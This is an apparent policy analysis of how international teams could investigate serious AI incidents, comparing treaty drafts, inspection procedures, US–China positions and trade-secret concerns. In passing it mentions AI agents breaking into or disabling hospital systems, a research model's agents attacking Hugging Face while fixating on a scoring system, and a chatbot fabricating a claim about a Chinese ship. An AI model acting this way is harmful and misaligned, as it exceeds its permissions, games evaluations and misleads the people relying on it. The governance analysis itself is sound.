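In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries met in private in London, at an annual conference called the Athens Roundtable, to discuss preparation for serious AI incidents. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, by The Future Society, the think tank that organised the conference, lists suggestions that had notable support, but it is not an agreed text. The suggestions include shared international databases of incidents, and secure channels between countries for incidents that affect more than one of them. Participants also wanted like-minded states, including middle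 powers and poorer countries, to agree on common positions before major summits.

They left most of the investigation to companies, which would look for root causes in both the model's behaviour and their own operations, and then report what they had fixed. A trusted intermediary could collect sensitive reports from companies and governments and pass on anonymised versions. This might persuade a company to admit a mistake it would otherwise hide, but an anonymised report is of little use to a hospital that needs to know whether its supplier's agent is safe.

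Two other suggestions would help outside investigators more. The first would require developers to document the models they use internally and make those records available to regulators in confidence. This would cover systems such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The second would void non-disclosure agreements that stop staff from reporting dangers to the authorities. But both depend on national law, and an international team would still need the host state to pass the information on.

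The participants disagreed about how closely countries could cooperate. Some thought common definitions and coordinated enforcement were necessary to stop companies from choosing the most lenient country. Others doubted that governments with different tolerances for risk would accept one system. The report recommends national systems that can exchange information without being identical, which is probably realistic for reporting. This approach works less well for an investigation, because the team needs the same log from any host state, even one whose law doesn't require anyone to keep it.

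An earlier proposal, the Global AI Observatory, would also have worked mainly with facts that others had collected. Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues proposed it in 2023 through the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, and modelled it on the UN's climate science panel. The observatory would have kept a standardised database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems, and published an annual report.

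Such a database could reveal a pattern that no single country would notice. If hospitals in Kenya, Peru and Vietnam each reported that an agent had mistaken a live database for a copy, an analyst might see that all three used the same model. An investigator would then know which developer to question, and other hospitals would have a warning in the meantime, although the entries would not explain the mistake.

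### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for efforts to build superintelligence. Above a certain level of capability or computing power, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers followed safety standards. It could also restrict how they released their models. Guterres said the following month that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but noted that only member states could create it. In 2024 his advisory body on AI decided not to recommend such an agency for the time being.

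OpenAI has since suggested a body that the United States would lead and China would join. Both of the most important host states would then be members, but membership alone would not guarantee access. China would have to open its laboratories to an organisation led by its main rival. American developers would have to accept inspectors from a body with Chinese members, or inspectors would have access in China but not in the United States. One possible compromise is to use inspectors from third countries, much as air accident investigators sometimes send a flight recorder to a neutral laboratory.

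*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) compares a wider range of institutional models: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. None of the four is an accident investigator. The standards organisation comes closest because it would need to see records if it monitored compliance, but its inspectors would check whether a developer had followed the rules rather than investigate what caused an incident.

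People who call for an IAEA for AI may also expect too much of such an agency, because the IAEA's inspection powers do not cover accidents. An AI agency with the same powers would have the right to count the chips in a data centre, but it would need an invitation to investigate why an AI agent running there had disabled a hospital.

### The inspections in the superintelligence draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest set of inspection rules for AI. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. The draft treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban new models whose training takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit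 that several models of 2025 already exceeded, and inspectors would have to approve any training run above 10²². Anyone who owns more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Article X adds challenge inspections for suspected cheating. They would work as follows:

1. A party with credible information about dangerous AI activities asks for an inspection. The draft's own information division can also prompt one.
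2. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, considers the information. It can ask for more, propose an inspection or drop the matter.
3. All the Council's members must approve the inspection.
4. The state where the site is located must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's call. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
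5. The inspectors enter. Both the state under inspection and the state that asked for the inspection must have approved them.
6. The inspectors give the Council only the information relevant to the treaty.

No state would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council agreed to change the limit. The draft's technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which could save days of argument. The 24-hour limit is far stricter than the chemical weapons treaty's, under which a state can hold inspectors outside a site for several days after they land.

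### Where a state could block an inspection

The Council's vote is the biggest obstacle to an inspection. Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it, whereas an AI inspection would go ahead only if every member of the Council approved. The draft does not require a member to abstain when the suspected site is on its own territory, so the United States could block an inspection in California, and China could block one in Shanghai.

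The United States and China could also protect other countries. If Kenya suspected a laboratory in India, India would have no vote, but either the United States or China could reject the request for reasons of its own. The Council may admit more members later, and the consensus rule would give each of them a veto too.

The Council has no deadline for deciding whether to call for the inspection, and the 24 hours begin only when it does. A member that wanted to help an ally could therefore delay the decision by repeatedly asking for more information. A separate complaints procedure gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, but if the matter then goes to the Council, the Council again has no deadline.

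The accused state can also obstruct an inspection when inspectors are chosen. It may reject the people the other side trusts most, and the draft has no procedure for breaking a deadlock. The technical body's lists would reduce this risk if being listed counted as final approval, but the draft doesn't specify that it does.

A state could grant access on time and still leave inspectors little to find. Searches at the gate do not protect logs, and Article X does not require data to be preserved after an inspection is requested. It also does not list what inspectors may open, copy or ask, so the host could admit them to the building and then dispute what they may do with each file.

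Scher and colleagues propose other checks besides challenge inspections. American and Chinese inspectors, working on the premises, would both have to give written approval for any training run above 10²² operations. The technical body would send all its information to both governments, and each would also run its own verification with its intelligence services. Because the two states would already be watching each other's data centres every day, a veto over one surprise visit would matter much less to them than to the other members, who would have neither a vote nor a right to the full information.

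### Why these inspections would not explain an accident

The draft treaty defines dangerous AI activities as those that substantially raise the risk of someone creating superintelligence. An AI agent deleting a hospital's records would not ordinarily qualify. The treaty would allow existing models to stay in use, so an agent using one could kill patients without anyone violating it.

The Hugging Face breach would fit a little better, because the main attacker was an unreleased research model. Inspectors might ask how much computing power OpenAI had used to train it and whether the techniques were legal. But they would have no mandate to ask why staff had let the test continue after an alarm, or why the agents had focused so much on the scoring system.

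Some of the draft's routine measures could still be very useful to an investigator after an accident. Operators of large chip clusters might have to declare what each workload was, and inspectors might rerun a sample of the workloads to check the declarations. The declarations and checks would leave a record outside the developer's control. Whistleblowers could report violations through a confidential channel, their non-disclosure agreements would not bind them, and member states would offer them and their families asylum.

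However, the draft's penalties would make engineers less willing to talk. If a state is building superintelligence, other members may respond with sanctions, sabotage of its computers or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. An engineer who told the treaty's inspectors about a loss of control might help justify a strike. To get candid accounts, investigators would need to belong to a separate body with its own confidentiality rules.

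Scher and colleagues accept that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty, and propose approaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. A joint accident inquiry might be a sensible early stage. It would require much less of a government than a ban on advanced training, and would give both sides some practice in handling each other's secrets.

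### A new agency, a coalition or a roster?

A permanent agency would have clear advantages if the main host states joined it. It could employ specialists who already knew how to read millions of lines of agent logs, keep secure computers for rerunning a model, and build a reputation for protecting secrets. METR's reviewers had six days in OpenAI's offices and spent part of that time learning what the data meant. An agency with standing access could learn that before an investigation began.

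But without the United States or China, an agency would have expensive equipment and little of the evidence it was meant to examine. To persuade them to join, negotiators might have to accept a veto like the one in the superintelligence draft, which could prevent the agency from investigating the developers most likely to have an incident.

A coalition could act without waiting for either country. The 20 countries that signed the Finnish–Norwegian Call already agree that governments should share reports of serious incidents, and the European Commission, which also signed, has legal powers over companies that sell models in the EU. These governments could promise to admit investigators to their own territory and to order local cloud companies to preserve data on the first day. They could also buy AI for public hospitals only from suppliers that agreed to keep logs and give them to an investigator.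 These steps would give investigators real access, though mainly to the customers' side of an incident.

The European Commission would need legal permission to share what it learned, because it has to protect companies' trade secrets. A coalition might also look like a group of AI importers targeting American companies. It could counter that impression by investigating its own members' developers first and publishing the results, including any that embarrassed a member.

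A roster of experts would cost even less. The UN Secretary-General already keeps lists of experts and laboratories that he can call on after an alleged chemical or biological attack. Governments could nominate AI engineers, forensic specialists and hospital safety experts in the same way, and attach them to the UN or to the international network of AI safety institutes. Kenya could then ask for a team on the day its hospital failed, but the team would have no more power over the developer than Kenya had.

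The safety institutes' staff have the right skills, but lending them out could reduce the institutes' access to models. The Athens participants pointed out that companies let these institutes test models before release partly because the institutes are not enforcers, and a developer might give less access if the same people later criticized it in a report. A rule against assigning blame would help, as would recruiting some of the roster from universities and from industries such as aviation, where investigators do not test models and so have no such access to lose.

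The best course for now is probably a roster, supported by a coalition whose members promise in advance to admit the roster's teams and preserve evidence. It could begin within months and would give affected states something they lack today. It would not solve the problem when a developer's host state refuses to help, but neither would an agency that the state could veto or decline to join. If the roster's first few inquiries were fair and leaked no secrets, a host state would have some reason to reconsider, and governments could later turn the roster into an agency.

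The table applies the five questions to each proposal. "Not stated" marks a point that the proposal leaves open.

| Proposal | What triggers an inquiry | Who may open one | Access | Can a state refuse? | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–Norwegian Call | Not stated; states would meet when a model crosses a capability threshold | Not stated | For evaluators before release; not stated for investigators | Not stated; the Call is not binding | Not stated |
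| Paris Call | Not stated; signatories would notify each other of serious incidents | Not stated; signatories will study a cooperation mechanism | For independent evaluators of models | Not stated | Non-sensitive evaluation results go into a public repository; not stated for inquiries |
| Bridgetown framework | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gomez and colleagues | Any of three immediate dangers, severe harm, or harm that needs international coordination | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
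| Athens Roundtable report by The Future Society | A serious incident, which the company reviews | The company | The company's own records; some records for regulators | Not stated | Companies report causes and fixes |
| Global AI Observatory | None; it would collect reports | Nobody | Reports that others submit | Not applicable | The observatory |
| OpenAI's 2023 authority | Work above a threshold of capability or computing power | The authority | Inspections and audits | Not stated | Not stated |
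| OpenAI's US-led body | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Standards organisation in Ho and colleagues | Possible checks on compliance | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Superintelligence draft by Scher and colleagues | Credible information about dangerous AI activities | Any party may ask; all Council members must approve | Entry within 24 hours; not stated what inspectors may examine | Yes, if it sits on the Council; others may reject inspectors | Findings go to the Council; publication not stated |

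## Would the United States and China accept an outside investigation?

Neither the United States nor China has offered to admit foreign investigators after an AI incident. In September 2026 they agreed to tell each other about serious incidents, which is a much smaller step. The American government opposes international oversight of AI in principle, while China supports it in principle but has often kept outsiders away when it was under suspicion. Both countries have still accepted intrusive foreign inspections in other fields when they got something in return.

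### The American position

In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The panel cannot inspect anything or tell a government what to do, so the United States was objecting to any UN role.

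A week later, at the AI summit in New Delhi, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States still signed the summit's non-binding declaration, as did China. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also attended Macron's meeting in Paris. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported beforehand that Washington would send a senior diplomat to the Barbados summit, where Chinese experts were also expected. After that summit, Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of a commitment from either country.

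The Trump administration prefers to leave scrutiny to the companies. On September 29 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI). According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force. *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, a newspaper column by 李 and 赫德林, points out that the Accord commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems but doesn't oblige them to notify a regulator or meet a deadline. The Accord also gives foreign governments no right to the auditors' findings.

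### The Chinese position

China voted to appoint the panel. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports an international AI institution within the UN framework, and its 2025 action plan calls on countries to share information about AI threats and develop emergency responses. That year Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely base. None of these proposals would give investigators a right of entry. They also stress respect for national sovereignty, which governments usually cite when they refuse inspections.

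At the September summit, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). Xi was more cautious in public and called for AI to remain under human control.

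China seems to tolerate scheduled inspections that apply to many countries, but to resist inquiries in which it is the suspect. It has admitted hundreds of routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency into civilian nuclear sites that it has offered for inspection. Yet it rejected the second phase of the WHO's search for the origin of COVID-19 and opted out of inquiries under the torture convention. An AI accident inquiry would also treat China as the suspect, so its response to these past inquiries is a better guide to what it would do than its voting record.

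The United States and China differ less in their records on inspections than in their speeches. Like China, the United States opens civilian nuclear sites to inspectors and keeps military ones closed. US law also lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on security grounds.

### What the incident channel covers

In their September agreement, the United States and China said they would hold a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the agreement, which use almost the same words, though the American text has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI". Neither text defines an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear what each side would have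 to tell the other.

Bessent gave a fuller description in a speech on November 10. According to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. So if an American company's agent broke into a hospital in Shanghai, Washington would warn Beijing, and the hospital could disconnect its systems and save its logs. That warning would be valuable, but the host state would decide whether to give it, and the affected state would hear the host state's version of events. The channel is only for notification, and neither government has mentioned access to records, sites or staff.

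Even notifying each other of incidents would require work that neither government has finished. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would need their own companies to report serious incidents before they could pass anything on. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notification. He thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. No federal law clearly requires American developers to report safety incidents, according to 李 and 赫德林, and two bills that would help have stalled in Congress. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing a reporting system, but it is not a regulator and cannot enforce one.

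Chinese commentators have asked for more detail than American officials have offered. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the two sides should settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. The last point would make reporting more like an obligation. There is still a dispute over who would judge whether an incident was serious. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), China insists on reciprocity because it doesn't want the Americans to set the threshold alone.

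The November exchanges settled little of this in public. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, days after Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Officials scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27, as part of the two countries' trade consultations (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). This arrangement involves senior officials, since Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both sets of talks, but a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the discussion of incidents. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

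An explanation does little to reassure another government that cannot check it. In 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. A month later, a senior American diplomat, Thomas Pickering, flew to Beijing and explained in detail that intelligence officers had used a flawed method to locate a different building and had failed to catch the error. China replied that the explanation was unconvincing. The United States paid compensation to the families and for the building, but many people in China still believe the attack was deliberate. Pickering may well have told the truth, but China could not verify his account. A hotline for AI incidents would let the two governments exchange explanations faster, but would not give either a way to verify them.

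### Trade secrets and model weights

A host state's most obvious reason to refuse is that an investigator could steal or pass on what makes its companies valuable. The usual answer is to hold the inspection on the developer's premises and keep the model weights there.

A simple limit on outgoing data can let investigators export transcripts while keeping most of a model's weights from leaving. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies a terabyte. Suppose investigators need 1,300 agent transcripts, roughly the number METR read, and each contains two million tokens at four bytes a token. The transcripts would total about ten gigabytes, or 1% of the model's size. A machine that lets out no more than 20 gigabytes could release all of them, but at most a fiftieth of the weights.

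Unfortunately, the transcripts are valuable too, because developers can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. Huxiu reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this in September. Billions of tokens of an advanced model's reasoning would be excellent training material, so a cautious host state would insist that investigators read the transcripts in the building and leave only with notes. They could still find the cause, but nobody outside could check their reading, and a government that disliked the findings could easily object on those grounds.

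### Military and intelligence uses

The same model may draft letters for a hospital and analyse intelligence for an army. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Investigators who searched a developer's logs could learn what the armed forces ask the models, or find a weakness that an enemy could exploit.

Managed access would let the host state close off military accounts and servers while opening the rest to investigators. A confidential annex would keep sensitive findings out of the public report. But other governments could still read the annex, which would not reassure the host state if one of them were China or the United States.

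A stronger safeguard comes from nuclear disarmament. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment that would measure a classified weapon component inside a sealed container and show inspectors only a red or a green light. In an AI investigation, an agreed program might run on the host state's own computers, search the classified logs, and report only whether the agent ever contacted the hospital's network.

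This has two weaknesses. First, the inspectors must trust that the logs going into the program are genuine, and the nuclear experts had not fully solved the equivalent problem when their project ended. Second, the inspectors must know what to ask. For example, a program that returns only yes or no would not have corrected METR's early misreading of the name "PHASEONE".

### Liability

An inquiry can produce evidence for lawsuits against a company and for claims against its government. A no-blame rule can reduce this risk, particularly if national law supports it. In the United States, nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a civil case for damages, although its staff's factual reports are admissible. An AI treaty could require members to pass similar laws.

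Governments can also compensate victims without admitting fault. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the United States eventually agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million while denying legal liability. A host state could make a similar offer early, so that families would not need the investigators' report to be paid.

American officials might not mind if an inquiry embarrassed a developer. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent holds OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face breach and argues that developers should be liable for what their agents do. But a government that wants a company punished at home may still object to foreigners collecting the evidence. Even if a rule kept the inquiry's report out of court, customers and investors could still read it and draw their own conclusions.

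### Distrust of the investigators

Governments have good historical reasons to suspect inspectors of spying. In January 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. Iraq had complained of spying for years, and few Western governments had believed it. When the Security Council replaced the inspectorate that December, it required the new staff to work for the UN rather than for their home governments, which had supplied and paid many of the previous inspectors.

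An AI body could follow that rule, draw its teams from a list both sides approved in advance, and exclude citizens of the host state and the affected state. But there may be few suitable people to list.

Most engineers who understand the largest models have worked for American or Chinese developers, hold shares in them, or hope to be hired by them. A team of Swiss and Brazilian academics would look neutral but might need weeks of the developer's help to understand the evidence. One solution is to let each side attach its own specialists as advisers, as air accident investigations do, while the neutral members write the findings.

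The investigators would need protection as well. In March 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American due diligence firm, and detained five of its Chinese staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors immunity from arrest. An expert hired informally by a hospital or the UN would have no such immunity and might sensibly decline to go.

### What could change the answer

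China has already accepted inspections it had long refused, to preserve its companies' access to foreign markets. For more than a decade, it kept American regulators from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. Under a 2020 US law, the companies faced delisting if this continued. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, when about 200 companies were at risk. More than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and their agency said it had obtained complete access for the first time. The inspectors could view some sensitive information but not keep copies.

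Two weeks before the deal, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York exchange. The threat of exclusion opened the records of ordinary companies, but some of the companies closest to the state left the market instead. AI developers might divide in the same way, and those with the most military work would probably be the ones to withdraw.

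Market access gives less leverage over the United States, which could answer a European threat of exclusion with tariffs. Reciprocity has a better record with the Americans. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket plant in Utah for 13 years while American inspectors did the same outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. The Americans X-rayed certain closed canisters to check that they did not contain a banned missile. Each side accepted the intrusion because it wanted to watch the other. Similarly, an American government that suspected Chinese AI laboratories of hiding accidents might admit a few Chinese engineers in exchange for sending its own to Shenzhen.

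But reciprocal inspection works best when both sides expect to learn about the same amount. American officials believe their companies are ahead, so they may expect to reveal more than they learn. Such arrangements also depend on the wider relationship between the countries. A later treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia then refused to resume them as relations collapsed over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

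An accident that hurt both countries might do more than any negotiation to persuade them to accept an outside investigation. Suppose an AI agent shut down payment systems in Chicago and Shanghai on the same afternoon. Both governments would want an explanation, and each would need to persuade the other that it had not ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how they would do this if agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A telephone call is weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would make the same call. Findings from engineers of both countries who had read the same logs would be much harder to dismiss. If only one country suffered, the other would have far less reason to open its records.

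Domestic pressure has led the Chinese government to admit outside investigators before. In April 2003, during the SARS epidemic, a retired army surgeon named Jiang Yanyong told journalists that the authorities were concealing cases in Beijing's military hospitals. Within two weeks, the government let a WHO team into some of those hospitals, dismissed the health minister and the mayor, and raised the city's official count from 37 cases to 339. Jiang's disclosure worked partly because the disease was still spreading and foreigners were already alarmed. If an AI accident were clearly over, officials could more easily wait for attention to fade.

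In the United States, pressure to accept an outside investigation would have to come through Congress or the states. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to 玉渊谭天 that California could go first and build trust while Washington moved slowly. California cannot conclude a treaty, but many leading American developers have their headquarters there. The state could require them to preserve the records of any serious incident, so that investigators would have records to examine if the federal government later agreed to an investigation.

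### Military AI

Most international work on AI safety leaves out armed forces. The UN scientific panel may study only non-military AI, and the Bridgetown summit did not cover military uses, according to HeadTopics. The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which governments recently extended to 2028, concern what armies may deploy rather than how to investigate accidents. In February 2026, at a conference in Spain on the military use of AI, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration of principles, but the United States and China did not.

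The incident that brought the two countries closest to a clash was nevertheless a military one. Huxiu recounts a CNN report that in the spring of 2026, during the conflict with Iran, an American special operations analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. According to the chatbot's report, the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found that the claim had no basis. The Pentagon did not comment, and China's foreign ministry said it knew nothing about the matter.

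An investigator would want to know what the analyst had asked, which documents the chatbot had used, and why several people believed the result. Every answer would reveal something about how the United States watches Chinese shipping. Nobody was hurt, so no victim had evidence to share, and the shipowner may not have known about the incident. Without the leak to CNN, China would have had no reason to ask about it.

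In Shenzhen the two leaders discussed military AI. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major operations. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says only that AI should remain under human control, and doesn't mention the armed forces. Even the American version would not have prevented the near miss, because humans made every decision in it, acting on a false report.

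A seat in the host state's own inquiry may be the most that an affected state can realistically expect. In February 2001 an American submarine surfaced under a Japanese fishing training ship off Hawaii and sank it, killing nine people. The US Navy held a public court of inquiry and invited a Japanese admiral, Isamu Ozawa, to sit with the three American admirals. He could question witnesses but had no vote. But Japan was an ally, and the collision exposed few secrets about American submarines. An inquiry into why an American military AI model had misread a Chinese ship would expose a good deal more to a rival.
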